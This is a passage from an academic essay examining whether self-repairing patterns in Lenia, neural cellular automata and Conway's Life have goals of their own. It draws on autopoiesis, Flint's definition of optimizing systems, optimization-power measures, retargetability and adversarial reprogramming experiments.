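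A dying bacterium also changes attractor, since its molecules drift towards equilibrium. That description is true, but it omits that an individual has come to an end. So redescribing an Orbium's death as a change of attractor doesn't show that the Orbium can't fail. We still need to know whether it is an individual of the relevant kind.

Ezequiel Di Paolo's 2005 account, which Horibe and colleagues summarize, also requires adaptivity. An adaptive system responds to its own drift towards the edge of viability and reverses harmful tendencies, so a creature could be doing badly without yet being dead. The Orbium makes its largest turns when it is probably close to the edge of its basin, but this doesn't show that it is responding to being close. Showing that would again require finding something in the creature that registers how near the edge is.

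Bedau doubts that depending on a supply is enough to give something a stake in its own survival. The vortex in a draining bath needs a constant flow of water, but in Bedau's view the vortex has no interests, so the water isn't good for it in the way water is good for a plant. Someone who holds the organizational view can agree about the vortex, but because it does nothing to keep the bath full. Deacon and García-Valdecasas, in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, start from self-organizing processes that tend to run themselves down, and argue that these can be linked so that each supplies the conditions the other needs and restrains the other's tendency to do so. On this account, a linked pair might have a goal, though a single process that only consumes its surroundings does not.

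### What the simulator supplies

An Orbium's parts depend on one another in something like this way. In an empty neighbourhood, even a cell at full value fades to nothing in about ten steps. A cell in the Orbium lasts only because its neighbours bring the average around it into the narrow range where its value grows, and they depend on their own neighbours in turn. If something breaks up the arrangement, the remaining cells fade under the same rule.

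Organisms have to build and repair the machinery that exploits the laws of physics, such as membranes and enzymes, but they don't have to keep the laws themselves working. Lenia's rule is much like a law of physics, so a sceptic who objects that the simulator applies it forever, with no effort from the creature, could say the same of organisms. The nearest thing to machinery in Lenia is the arrangement of cell values, which the creature does renew at every step.

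The objection has more force against the lizard. Its rule was trained on one picture over thousands of rounds, which makes it more like a genome than a general law. An organism has to copy and repair its genome, but the lizard's parameters are stored outside the grid and would stay intact even if someone erased every cell.

*Flow-Lenia* offers a partial remedy. It can make the parameters of the update rule part of the moving material, so that different creatures carry different rules with them. A creature would then have something like a genome to maintain, though the simulation would still supply the general formula that uses those parameters.

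The Orbium is precarious in that its parts would vanish without one another, but it never has to find anything to continue, because nothing it needs runs out. Writers who stress mutual dependence have some reason to grant it a minimal standard of its own. Deacon and García-Valdecasas require processes that lower entropy locally, so on their view a model with no thermodynamics can at best imitate such processes.

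### A glider that needs coarse steps

The line between what a pattern does and what the simulator does for it is particularly hard to draw for a glider described by Davis (2024), in *Non-Platonic Autopoiesis of a Cellular Automaton Glider in Asymptotic Lenia*. Asymptotic Lenia replaces the growth function with a target function T, which turns the average U around a cell into a value between 0 and 1. The cell's value A then moves part of the way towards it:

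A(new) = A + Δt·(T(U) − A)

Each cell here reduces its distance from a target, but its neighbourhood resets that target at every step, and nothing in the system contains a target for the glider's shape.

The equation describes continuous change, which a computer approximates in steps of size Δt. Smaller steps should bring the simulation closer to the equation, so a glider that is a solution of the equation should survive them. Davis's glider lasted 100 steps with Δt = 0.2, but disappeared earlier with both a larger step, Δt = 0.26, and a smaller one, Δt = 0.17. Making the spatial grid too fine could also destroy it. Davis counted the glider as stable while its total value stayed between 0.9 and 1.3 times the starting value. The runs were short, so they do not show that the glider would last indefinitely, even with Δt = 0.2.

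Other gliders behave this way too. Davis (2024), in *Discretization-Dependent Dissolution of Gliders in (Dis)Continuous Systems*, tested gliders in six kinds of system, including neural cellular automata, and about half needed a certain coarseness of simulation. One Lenia glider, *Scutium gravidus*, was stable with a step of 0.3 but not 0.2. At another setting it lasted 1,024 steps when the computer stored numbers with 16 bits but failed with 32 or 64, so its survival there depended on rounding error. The Orbium, as expected, stayed stable as the steps became finer. *The Glider Equation for Asymptotic Lenia* (2025) derives a condition for gliders from the continuous equations, so at least some of asymptotic Lenia's gliders are not products of coarse simulation.

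A much simpler system shows how an attractor can exist in the program and not in the equation. Davis discusses the logistic equation, df/dt = f(1 − f), in which any positive starting value approaches 1. A computer applies it as

f(new) = f + Δt·f(1 − f)

With small steps the program also settles at 1. With Δt = 2.2 it alternates between about 0.75 and 1.16, and it returns to this cycle after a small nudge. The cycle is an attractor of the program but not of the equation. Davis suggests that some gliders may arise in a similar way, because a coarse step in effect replaces the stated equation with one that suits the pattern better. The dependence on rounding suggests that this can't be the whole explanation.

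The program with Δt = 0.2 is a definite rule, and under it the glider holds together through the interactions of its cells. Conway's Life has no underlying continuous equation, and nobody considers its glider less real for that. The simulator's errors apply everywhere on the grid, so they are part of the rule rather than a separate mechanism that maintains the glider. Davis's result does rule out crediting the glider's self-maintenance to the continuous equation. Changing Δt also changes the rule rather than the state, so the narrow range of settings in which the glider survives doesn't measure its basin of attraction. Measuring the basin would require holding Δt at 0.2 and disturbing the glider.

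### Goals that come from history

Other views base the standard on how a system came about. Barandiaran and Rama note that most work on biological norms still ties them to evolutionary history. On this account, a heart is for pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped earlier animals survive, so a heart that stops pumping has failed.

For the lizard, training takes the place of selection, so on a history-based view we can define what counts as an error without finding a record of the picture in the running grid. Untrained Lenia creatures have no target picture, but Chan found many of the 400 species through interactive evolution, in which a person repeatedly picks out patterns and the computer varies them. That history might make lasting or looking interesting a standard for those creatures, but it hardly makes turning away from occluded regions one, since nobody was selecting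 for that.

The trainer's target may not be the lizard's own goal. The Principia Cybernetica Web distinguishes autonomous systems, whose basic goal is their own survival, from "allopoietic" systems such as thermostats, whose designers build in their goals and whose function is to produce something other than themselves. Bedau imagines an animal that has a marble in a bowl as an organ of balance, or a person who uses one to test whether a surface is steady. The marble would roll as it would in any bowl, but it would be part of a goal-directed system because its behaviour would benefit the animal or the person. By that standard, the lizard is like the marble used as an instrument. Its repairs serve the researchers' goal, but this does not establish whether it has a goal of its own.

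A goal that began with someone else can become a system's own. Shepherds bred dogs to herd sheep, but the dogs themselves want to herd them. Unlike the lizard, a sheepdog already maintains a life into which herding fits. This is a difference in present organization, so the history-based view can't explain it without using part of the rival view.

The two views disagree most clearly about repairs and failures that training never covered. Before Mordvintsev and colleagues had trained any pattern on wounds, their lizard could already regrow well. On the history-based view, that healing was a lucky by-product of training the lizard to grow and persist, while the same healing in a lizard trained on wounds was the purpose of its rule. On the self-maintenance view, the two repairs have the same status.

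The automata that Zuo and colleagues trained only to grow from a seed are the opposite case. They matched their pictures when the training required it, and most then fell apart. They had met the standard of their training, but if they were individuals with a standard of their own, falling apart was a clear failure. The blue gecko that healed green failed by the standard of its training, which called for a change of colour only on a signal, but succeeded as a self-maintaining pattern because it survived.

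## Optimizing systems and optimization power

Flint's definition of an optimizing system, from *The ground of optimization*, depends only on where a system ends up, how widely its starting points can vary, and whether interference along the way changes the result. The ball in the bowl meets this definition, though Flint counts it as a weak case. Judging a repair by its history, or by what it does for the pattern, requires more information than a recording of the grid provides.

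### Flint's definition

An optimizing system tends to move from anywhere in a broad basin of attraction into a much smaller set of target configurations, and it keeps doing so despite perturbations. Flint notes that this is very close to a dynamical system whose attractor is the target set. According to a review posted under Flint's essay, the condition about perturbations is redundant, because a perturbed system that remains inside its basin will still reach the target set.

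One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It holds an estimate x and keeps lowering the quantity (x² − 2)² by repeating

x(new) = x − 0.004·x·(x² − 2)

The program's estimate, x, starts at 1 and gradually rises to 1.41421, approximately the square root of 2. If someone changes x to 5 while the program is running, it still converges to the same value. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if a variable were changed this way.

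Flint overstates the basin when he says that any starting number will work. Overwriting x with −1 sends the program to −1.41421, which makes (x² − 2)² just as small. Overwriting it with 30 makes it jump to about −78 and then move further from zero at every step. Much like the blue gecko that healed green, the program overwritten with −1 settles into the wrong one of two stable states.

Robustness, for Flint, depends on how many dimensions we can push a system along without changing where it ends up, and how far we can push it. A ball in a valley still rolls to the bottom if we change its position or velocity, but it stops rolling if we turn it into a cube. If we add a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over a barrier placed across the slope. Flint therefore says that the ball alone shows a weak degree of optimization and the ball with the robot a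 stronger one, with a continuous range in between. The robot also brings new weaknesses. One flipped bit in its memory may disable it, while hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling.

The target set has to be small compared with the basin, which excludes the bottle cap. Daniel Filan had raised the cap as a problem for definitions of optimization, since it confines water to a tiny share of the places it could be. Flint replies that the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is the same size as the basin, and a molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to return. The universe as a whole is heading for maximum disorder, but it also fails the condition, or nearly fails it, because almost all of its possible configurations are already about that disordered.

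An optimizing system is not necessarily a goal-directed agent. Flint places agents inside the larger class of optimizing systems, and so can count the ball as an optimizing system without giving it a goal. A robot with the goal of moving a ball is an agent, while a tree is an optimizing system but not an agent. The review criticizes the essay for never explaining what separates agents from other optimizing systems, and suggests that the difference is learning. On this view, an agent can bring about its outcome in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The lizard's parameters stay fixed after training, so any learning would have to take place in the cell values.

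### Which part does the optimizing

Flint's second measure, duality, is the extent to which we can divide a system into a part that optimizes and a part that it works on. A robot moving a vase is easy to divide this way, but a tree isn't, although it is very robust and can grow back even after someone cuts it off at the base of the trunk. Flint rejects two candidates for the part of the tree that optimizes. Natural selection explains how such a tree came to exist, but it isn't the process that makes the new shoots grow, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. Flint thinks we can't assign the optimizing to one part of the tree, just as we can't assign the orbiting to only the planet or only the star.

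The first of these arguments also applies to the lizard. Training produced its rule but plays no part in repairing damage.

How much duality the lizard has depends on where we draw its boundary. Flint insists on analysing whole physical systems, which for a program means the computer. The computer divides quite well into a stored network that acts and a grid that it acts on. A reader can erase half the grid and see it recover, but scrambling the network's parameters would probably ruin the lizard permanently. If we instead treat the rule as the physics of the lizard's world, the parameters are no longer part of the system. The lizard is then more like the tree, because every cell both acts on its neighbours and responds to them.

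Either way, the lizard can be an optimizing system without a sensor, because Flint's definition doesn't require duality inside the pattern, such as a separate part that measures damage.

### Robustness in the Game of Life

Krakovna and Kumar turned robustness into a formal definition for Conway's Life. It works by cutting and pasting. Take a pattern p, a grid c that serves as its surroundings or "context", and a mask m that marks where p goes:

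c(p) at cell (i, j) = p(i, j) if m covers the cell, and c(i, j) otherwise

The mask normally covers the pattern's live cells and a margin of one cell around them. A property P is a set of grids, and a run achieves P if it reaches one of those grids at some step. Then:

p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the run starting from c(p) achieves P.

For the eater, C could contain grids with a glider that the eater will absorb, and P could contain a single grid, empty except for the eater. A system seems more like an optimizer the larger C is and the smaller P is. Krakovna and Kumar haven't settled on whether to measure these sizes by the number of grids, the number of live cells or the length of the shortest description.

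Their comparison with Flint's cases fits in a table, with the tree added:

| Flint's case | Optimizing system? | Flint's reason | Counterpart in Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | Rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley | Eater |
| Ball in a valley with a robot | Yes, more strongly | The robot gets the ball past obstacles | A "mobile eater", which is hypothetical |
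| Tree | Yes | Grows to full size again after losing branches or its trunk | None given |
| Satellite in orbit | No | Stays on whatever orbit a push leaves it in | Glider |
| Bottle cap | No | Keeps water in but never brings it back | Block |

Under this definition, perturbations can come only from the context, such as a glider that will hit the pattern after 50 steps. The definition doesn't cover deleting a corner of the block or erasing part of the lizard with a mouse, because pasting always starts with the whole pattern. Krakovna and Kumar leave such interventions from outside the grid to an alternative definition.

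A run can also achieve a property without keeping it. If we apply the definition to neural cellular automata, the ones that Zuo and colleagues trained only to grow from a seed all achieved their target picture, but none kept it. Under Krakovna and Kumar's stronger condition, a run fixes a property if the property holds at every step from some point on.

A bigger problem is that the definition lets us choose P freely. If P contains every grid that can result from pasting p into any surroundings, every run achieves P before the first step, and p is perfectly robust. Krakovna and Kumar had a similar problem with the empty grid, which they originally counted as an optimizing system because a few stray live cells dropped onto it soon die out. They withdrew this when they realized that stray cells also die out in the empty space around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would qualify.

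Whether the glider counts as an optimizing system also depends on the choice of P. A collision that deflects the glider makes it fail if P requires a glider on the original diagonal, but not if P allows a glider at any position, facing any direction. Krakovna and Kumar ignore position when they describe a glider crossing an empty grid.

An Orbium is like the ball in its shape, which recovers after a disturbance, and like the satellite in its heading, which doesn't. It is therefore an optimizing system if the target set is the whole family of states that Cool and colleagues treat as its attractor, but not if the target set includes only Orbiums on the original course. Flint was unsure whether dynamical systems theory studies attractors that pull along only some dimensions. According to the review, such attractors are entirely standard, and this family is one.

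### Why an orbit is not a limit cycle

Flint later uses a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle. This conflicts with the verdict in the table, because Flint counts a limit cycle as a kind of target set. The table's verdict should take precedence over the later example.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Limit Cycles* (2011) defines a limit cycle as an isolated closed curve, which nearby trajectories spiral towards or away from. A satellite's circular orbit 7,000 km from the centre of the Earth isn't a limit cycle, because the nearby trajectories include other closed curves. If the satellite were moved to a circular orbit at any height up to 1 km above the first, it would circle there just as steadily.

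This is because gravity alone doesn't change the satellite's total energy. The higher orbit has more energy, so the satellite can't return to the lower one unless something takes the surplus away. *Section 1.4*, from a set of online notes on dynamical systems, uses this argument to show that energy-conserving systems have no attracting fixed points. If all nearby trajectories ended at the same point, they would all need that point's energy from the start. A pendulum clock can have a limit cycle because friction removes surplus energy and the clockwork replaces what is missing.

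The effects of a push can still add up in a neutrally stable system. Each lap of the higher orbit takes 1.2 seconds longer, so the satellite falls about 9 km further behind its old schedule each time. Similarly, an Orbium turned slightly off course keeps drifting further from its old path.

The Orbium is otherwise unlike the idealized satellite, because it strongly restores its shape and the satellite restores nothing. Flint could have illustrated a limit cycle better with the first of Kvalsund and Stovold's geckos, which returned to the same tiny loop after faint noise disturbed it.

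### Counting bits

Flint's test is how reliably a system reaches its target. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks how unlikely the result would have been by chance:

optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as the one reached / all possible outcomes)

Optimization power is measured in bits, relative to a preference ordering that ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Altair's *draft introduction to optimization* (2023) gives the example of flipping three coins and preferring heads. Three heads is the best of eight outcomes, so it scores 3 bits. Two heads scores only 1 bit, because four of the eight outcomes have at least two heads.

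A simplified lizard can be drawn on a grid of 40 by 40 cells, each either black or white, which allows 2^1,600 possible pictures. A rule that always ends in one exact lizard reaches only one of these, so it scores 1,600 bits. A ball that always comes to rest within the same millimetre of a one-metre trough reaches a thousandth of the possible places, so it scores log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

The lizard scores higher than the ball, but a rule that turns every cell white also scores 1,600 bits if a blank grid is the preferred outcome, because it too ends in one exact picture. This makes the lizard's lead less impressive.

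A set of balls can also score higher than the lizard. Bits from independent parts add up, so a tray of 161 separate troughs, each with its own ball, scores about 1,605 bits. The measure doesn't reflect that the lizard's cells form a picture together while the balls are independent of one another.

Optimization power also doesn't measure the ability to repair damage. A program that draws the lizard once and then stops scores 1,600 bits, but it doesn't restore the tail if someone erases it. A program that copies the lizard from a stored file at every step gets the same score and repairs any damage to the picture at once. This second program has as much optimization power as the self-repairing lizard and is more robust. But it measures nothing and copies the file whether or not the picture needs repair, and few people would call it the better example of pursuing a goal.

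Yudkowsky considers it useful to talk about optimization when we can predict a system's narrow final outcome but not the steps towards it, so a high score alone is not sufficient. If a coin always comes up heads, we don't need to describe it as optimizing for heads. The same applies to the rule that blanks the grid, because we can easily predict both the steps and the outcome.

### What the score depends on

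The preference ordering matters most. Suppose the lizard covers 500 of the 1,600 cells, and that a rule has just left the grid blank:

| How the pictures rank | Score of the blank grid |
|---|---|
| The fewer black cells, the better | 1,600 bits |
| The more cells match the lizard, the better | About 171 bits |
| The exact lizard is best and all other pictures tie | 0 bits |

The middle score comes from the lizard's white background. A blank grid matches the lizard in 1,100 cells, a random picture matches it in about 800, and only about one picture in 2^171 does as well as the blank grid. Judged as a lizard, the blank grid therefore beats the ball by a factor of 17.

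Altair suggests looking at the change between two states instead of at one state. If p is the share of outcomes at least as good as a given state, then

relative optimization = log₂(p before / p after)

This suits repair better, because it measures what the system did after the wound. If we rank pictures by how many cells match the lizard, a lizard with 25 black cells erased scores about 1,418 bits, and healing it adds 182. If we instead rank pictures by how few black cells they have, the other rule adds 1,429 bits by blanking a complete lizard, nearly eight times as much as the repair added.

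An ordering also ranks a state as it is now, regardless of what it will become. Altair gives the example of a rocket that will carry samples back to Earth. Before launch, the samples are no more optimized than they would be if the rocket had blown up. Similarly, a seed about to grow into a lizard scores about one bit more than an empty grid, because it has a single black cell.

The score also depends on how the state is described. Locating the ball to a thousandth of a millimetre raises its score from 10 bits to 20, although the ball behaves as before. If a gecko's channels each have 256 possible values, one exact picture in the four visible channels scores 51,200 bits, and one exact state of all 16 channels scores 204,800, three quarters of which comes from the 12 hidden channels.

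Some of the distinctions that mattered most earlier hardly affect the score. A gecko that may heal either green or blue has two pictures in its target set instead of one, so it scores one bit less than a gecko that always heals green. Yet whether the blue gecko had reached its goal depended entirely on whether the target set included the blue picture. Letting a Lenia creature move and turn freely also lowers the score only slightly. On the small black-and-white grid, accepting a shape at any of 1,600 positions and 360 headings lowers the score by about 19 bits out of 1,600.

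The last choice is the baseline, the probabilities that would apply without any optimization. So far we have simply assumed that every picture is equally likely. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the same problem with the usual explanation that a one-in-a-million result would take a million random tries, because it is unclear what counts as a random try.

Altair illustrates this with space probes dropped onto a foggy planet. The probes roll long distances and gather in clusters, which seems remarkable to anyone who expected them to stay where they landed. Once we know that the planet has craters, we expect the clusters, and their score falls. Similarly, someone who has studied the rule expects a lizard with near certainty, so for them the lizard scores almost nothing.

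In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), one critic objects that nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. Altair answers that the measure gives only the amount of optimization, relative to what an observer believed beforehand, and that whether optimization is happening depends on whether the state moves up an ordering. Another participant replies that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". The number of bits therefore depends partly on the observer, which makes it an awkward basis for deciding whether a goal belongs to the lizard.

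A more informative baseline would compare the lizard's rule with other rules, rather than its picture with other pictures. Hamon and colleagues' random search found 30 moving creatures among 117,000 rules, so producing one would score about 12 bits. Nobody seems to have made the equivalent count for neural cellular automata. If half of all random rules emptied the grid, blanking it would score only 1 bit, and the lizard would score much higher. But this score measures how hard it is to find a suitable rule, so it reflects the optimization done by the training rather than by the rule itself. A rule that grew the lizard but never repaired it could score nearly as well.

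### Accepting the ball

Altair leads Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, and in *About this wiki* describes the statements on the group's wiki about optimization as Dovetail's own opinions. One of the wiki's pages, *Defining optimization*, acknowledges that most attempted definitions count anything moving through a basin of attraction as optimizing, even though people are usually interested in optimization that is surprising or impressive. The group accepts that such systems count, and considers agents the more interesting cases.

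Dovetail says it wants a definition because of the danger from powerful AI systems, and Krakovna and Kumar give a similar reason for studying agency. For that purpose, it matters little if a broad category includes some harmless systems.

Counting a ball rolling downhill as an optimizing system has the advantage that no condition is needed to exclude it. Nagel tried to exclude it with a condition about independent variables and Heylighen with one about energy, and both conditions had problems. Dovetail needs no such condition because calling the ball an optimizing system has no important consequences. *Order-theoretic optimization* stresses that the ordering needn't be anyone's preference, so the ball can move up an ordering that ranks lower positions as better without preferring them.

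Dovetail's *Optimization* uses a broader definition, under which a system is optimizing if its trajectory goes up a given ordering of states. A ball in a frictionless bowl does this on its way down, before it climbs the other side. A satellite on an elongated orbit does it for half of every lap, if states nearer the Earth rank higher. Flint's definition excludes both because neither has an attractor. Dovetail measures the strength of optimization by its robustness and duration, so these cases count as weak and brief. The definition also has to handle orderings that someone makes up afterwards to fit whatever a system did, which would make almost anything a strong optimizer. Altair considers this problem solved in a separate draft.

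*Robust Constraint*, an unsigned work in progress, by contrast calls Flint's definition "way too lenient". It rejects any notion of optimization that includes a ball rolling downhill, unless a good theory or evidence of usefulness supports it. It proposes describing how robustly something constrains a system's later states instead, because "constraint" doesn't suggest a purpose. The word would apply equally well to the ball, the lizard and the rule that blanks the grid.

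Both sides agree that the ball isn't trying to do anything, but they disagree about whether calling its behavior "optimization" is misleading. Dovetail's usage works as long as readers don't infer from "the lizard optimizes" that the lizard has a goal. That inference is easy to make, because in ordinary speech people optimize for something they want.

Counting the ball as an optimizing system therefore makes "agent" the harder term to define. Dovetail describes agents, unlike the ball, as "trying", and puts the word in quotation marks. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair gives the more definite criterion that an agent must be able to choose between gambles. Suppose that five outcomes rank from A, the worst, to E, the best. One action gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't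 determine which action is better, so an agent also needs some measure of how much better one outcome is than another.

Nothing in the lizard or the Orbium is known to make such a choice. By this criterion, both patterns are in the same category as the ball, however well they repair themselves. Altair applies the same reasoning to natural selection, which keeps some mutations and loses others without weighing odds. The criterion may be too strict to identify everything with a goal, since the cells of a salamander regrowing a leg probably don't weigh gambles either.

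## Changing the target and finding another route

A guided torpedo probably doesn't weigh gambles, but its crew can set it on a different ship and it will chase that one just as well. A ball in a bowl is different, because someone usually has to reshape the bowl to change where the ball comes to rest. This suggests testing for goals by changing a system's target and checking whether it pursues the new one equally well. A second test is to block the usual route and see whether the system finds another.

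### Retargetability

Flint's third measure of an optimizing system in *The ground of optimization*, after robustness and duality, is retargetability. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target set without making it worse at converging. Changing a few memory registers makes a robot carry a vase to a new place. Reversing one sign in its code could make it take a ball to the highest point of a valley instead of the lowest. Flint thinks retargetability may be a sign of something like an agent. A tree is an intermediate case, because giving it leaves of a new shape would mean editing the genes in all its cells at once.

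Flint says that no microscopic change will generally retarget a ball in a valley, but a ball can be slightly retargetable, more so in some bowls than in others. For example, tilting a shallow dish shaped like part of a sphere with a radius of one metre by one degree moves its lowest point about 1.7 cm, and the ball will return to the new point after every small push.

Krakovna and Kumar give a formal version for Conway's Life. It builds on their definition of robustness, with "contexts" again meaning possible surroundings:

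p is retargetable for a set of goals G if there is a set of contexts C such that, for every property P in G, some pattern p′ that differs only slightly from p is robust for P within C.

A system is more retargetable if smaller changes can redirect it toward more goals in more contexts. One example is a glider gun, a pattern that keeps firing gliders. Turning the gun can send gliders into any chosen quarter of the grid. This counts as a small change because the instruction is short, even though many cells change.

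This example shows how lenient the definition is. Conway's rule is the same in all four directions, so rotating a pattern rotates its behaviour too. A single glider near the centre can therefore be rotated to reach any quarter of the grid. This makes it as retargetable as the gun for these four goals, although Krakovna and Kumar don't count it as an optimizing system.

Their other example is a pattern that works as a general-purpose computer, where a new input produces a new output. It illustrates why they suspect that a pattern can't easily be both robust and retargetable. If a small change can redirect a pattern, its surroundings may make that change by accident, for example by altering the computer's input. How serious this is depends on whether disturbances can reach the part that sets the target. A thermostat with a locked cover over its dial keeps working despite open windows and cold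 weather, and anyone with the key can still change the set point.

### The lizard at an angle

In the fourth experiment of *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, the team replaced the two gradients that each of the lizard's cells perceives with mixtures of them:

first gradient = cos θ × (left to right) − sin θ × (top to bottom)

second gradient = sin θ × (left to right) + cos θ × (top to bottom)

The pattern grew at the chosen angle with the network's parameters unchanged. This shows some robustness to conditions that training never covered, because a rotated picture no longer lines up with the cells of the grid. The team points out that in a world without pixels the result would hardly be surprising, since rotation would only change the frame of reference.

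The experimenter sets the new target by choosing θ, a single number in the rule. The network's parameters still determine everything else about the lizard, so the possible targets are all the same lizard at different angles.

Biologists have produced two-headed flatworms. When they cut these worms up in plain water, the pieces regrow as two-headed worms, and so do later generations. Mordvintsev and colleagues take this to mean that DNA alone does not determine the worm's shape, and that a physiological circuit stores a set point for it, which is easier to rewrite than a hard-coded shape. After changing the worm's state, the experimenters did not have to keep intervening, whereas the lizard grows at an angle only while the program uses the altered gradients.

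### Automata with a goal as an input

Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi (2022), in *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata*, built automata that can change targets while they run. A second small network, the goal encoder, turns the number of the chosen goal into a list of changes, one for each hidden channel. At every step, the program adds these changes to the hidden channels of every living cell before the main network computes its update. Training adjusts both networks together, with a randomly chosen goal for each grid.

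In the first task, the goals were ten emojis. The main network had about 10,000 parameters and the encoder about 1,900. After 100,000 rounds of training, the automaton could turn any of the emojis into any other and keep the new one stable.

In the second task, the goals were for a salamander to stay still or to move one cell up, down, left or right every eight steps. The encoder was a table of 160 numbers, 32 for each goal. Training used a 64 by 64 grid, but the salamander also followed a person's commands on a 192 by 192 grid, changing direction repeatedly for thousands of steps without falling apart.

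During training, all the salamander's cells updated at every step. When each cell had only a 75% chance of updating at each step, the salamander still moved and roughly kept its shape. At 25% to 50%, it lost its shape but still shifted slightly in the right direction. Sudhakaran and colleagues describe this as robustness when only a portion of the cells receive the goal. But a different random set of cells misses each step, so every cell soon receives the goal. Testing whether uninformed cells follow informed ones would require withholding the goal from the same cells throughout.

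The user chooses the goal as a number kept outside the grid, and the trained parameters determine what each number means. The number works like a thermostat setting, except that a thermostat can also be set to values nobody has tried before. The team tested an encoder that takes the emoji itself as input, which produced more detailed pictures, but they report no tests on pictures outside the training set. They also report no tests with damage, so we don't know whether the automaton repairs all ten emojis equally well.

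### Overriding the lizard's rule

The goal-guided automata learned to switch targets, but the original lizard had only one. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues, 2021) describes two attempts to redirect the lizard without changing its rule.

In one experiment, researchers planted cells with a different rule among the lizard's own cells, but not in its tail, and trained that rule to make the tail disappear. With 10% of cells planted, the tail vanished in some runs and only shrank in others, and sometimes the whole pattern became unstable. Turning the lizard red was harder. Planting 10% of cells did nothing, while planting 60% turned some of the original cells red but left the pattern unstable in longer runs.

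A similar attack worked much better on automata that recognize handwritten digits. The cells that make up a digit exchange signals until they agree on which digit it is. Even when only 1% of the cells were planted, they could sometimes make the rest agree on "eight". Randazzo and colleagues suggest that these cells are easier to influence because the digit may change at any time, so they must keep responding to distant signals. The lizard's cells never had to become anything else. This fits Krakovna and Kumar's suspicion about robustness and retargetability, but the two automata do such different jobs that comparing them can't settle whether it is right. Randazzo and colleagues also expect automata trained on several patterns to be easier to redirect, and the goal-guided automata would be a good test of this.

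The other method was to multiply the 16 channels of every living cell by the same 16 by 16 matrix, A, at every step. The matrix is symmetric, so it contains only 136 independent numbers. The team trained matrices for six new targets, including a red lizard, a blue lizard and a tailless lizard. The headless lizard was the least successful, because it also lost other details, such as the white markings on its back. When the team stopped applying the matrix for the tailless lizard, the tail grew back.

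They could also adjust the strength of the effect:

A_k = kA + (1 − k)I

Here I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. At k = 1 the lizard has no tail, and as k falls to 0 the tail becomes more complete. With k slightly below 0, the tail grows longer than normal, although nobody had trained the lizard for this. With k further below 0, the lizard grows without limit.

The lizard's own parameters still specify an ordinary lizard, and the matrix, found by a training program, specifies the difference. Together they act as a new rule with a different attractor. The tail's return shows that the matrix had not permanently changed a target inside the lizard. The flatworm experiments do seem to have made that kind of lasting change in the worm.

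The matrix also acts like the steady wind on the ball, because it disturbs the lizard at every step and the lizard does not cancel its effect. This isn't a fair test of error correction, since the matrix was trained to defeat the lizard, but it does show that a pattern that can heal wounds may not resist a continuing disturbance.

### Steering a creature from outside

A Lenia creature can change course without any change to its rule, because its heading is neutral. In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) trained a program to exploit this. The program's input is the last four states of the grid. At each step it can add 0.3 to every cell within a small circle, subtract 0.3 or do nothing. It learned by reinforcement, trying actions and receiving a score for the results. The score usually included a penalty for each intervention.

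In the first task, the score depended on keeping the sum of all cell values near a target. The program could do this by constantly adding and removing material, but a self-maintaining creature of the right size would keep the sum there without further intervention. At mid-range targets, the program often produced creatures that then lasted 5,000 steps without its help. At high targets, it sometimes made several creatures whose combined total was near the target. Flint describes people doing something similar when they push the world into a basin of attraction and then stop intervening.

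A second program learned to turn existing creatures towards a chosen direction. Cvjetko and colleagues scored it by the cosine of the angle between the creature's heading and the target, so a perfect match scores 1 and a right angle scores 0. They trained it on 24 creatures and half of all directions, then tested it on the rest too:

| | Directions used in training | New directions |
|---|---|---|
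| Creatures used in training | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| New creatures | 0.91 | 0.76 |

A constant error of 24 degrees would score 0.91, and one of about 40 degrees would score 0.76. These averages cover all 200 steps of each run, including the time a creature needs to turn. The program therefore performs better with unfamiliar creatures than with unfamiliar directions.

The target direction is an input to the program, drawn at random in training, and nothing in the creature corresponds to it. After a brief push, the creature keeps its new heading without help, but only because nothing turns it back. If something else knocked it off course, only the program could correct the heading. The retargetable system is the creature and the program together, just as it is the ball and the robot together in Flint's valley.

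### The filings and Romeo

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo near Juliet. With nothing in the way, both take the straightest path. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card, whereas Romeo soon climbs a wall between him and Juliet or finds a way round it. James wrote that "with the lover it is the end which is fixed," while the path can change indefinitely. According to *Introduction to William James*, his criterion for the presence of mind was the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to reach them.

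The ball in the bowl fails this test because a ridge across the slope stops it. The repair experiments haven't really tested the lizard this way, since the wounds leave the surrounding cells free to grow straight into the gap. A harder test would be to cut off the tail and keep a strip of cells at its base empty. The body could then rebuild the tail only by growing outside its normal outline and around the strip, which would take the picture further from the target for a while. The Lenia creatures that Hamon and colleagues selected get past obstacles, but after training they have no particular place to reach, so it is unclear what would count as a detour.

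### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for detours in a much simpler system, a row of 100 numbers in random order. An ordinary sorting program rearranges such a row from above. In this study, each number ran its own copy of a rule, and all of them ran in parallel. There were three rules:

- Bubble: a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with its right neighbour if it is larger.
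- Insertion: a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller, but only once the numbers to its left are in order.
- Selection: a number tries to move to a target position, at first the far left. It swaps with the number there if it is smaller. Otherwise its target moves one place to the right.

All three rules sort the row. The team froze up to three numbers to create obstacles. Some frozen numbers never started a swap but still moved when another number swapped with them, while the rest could not move at all.

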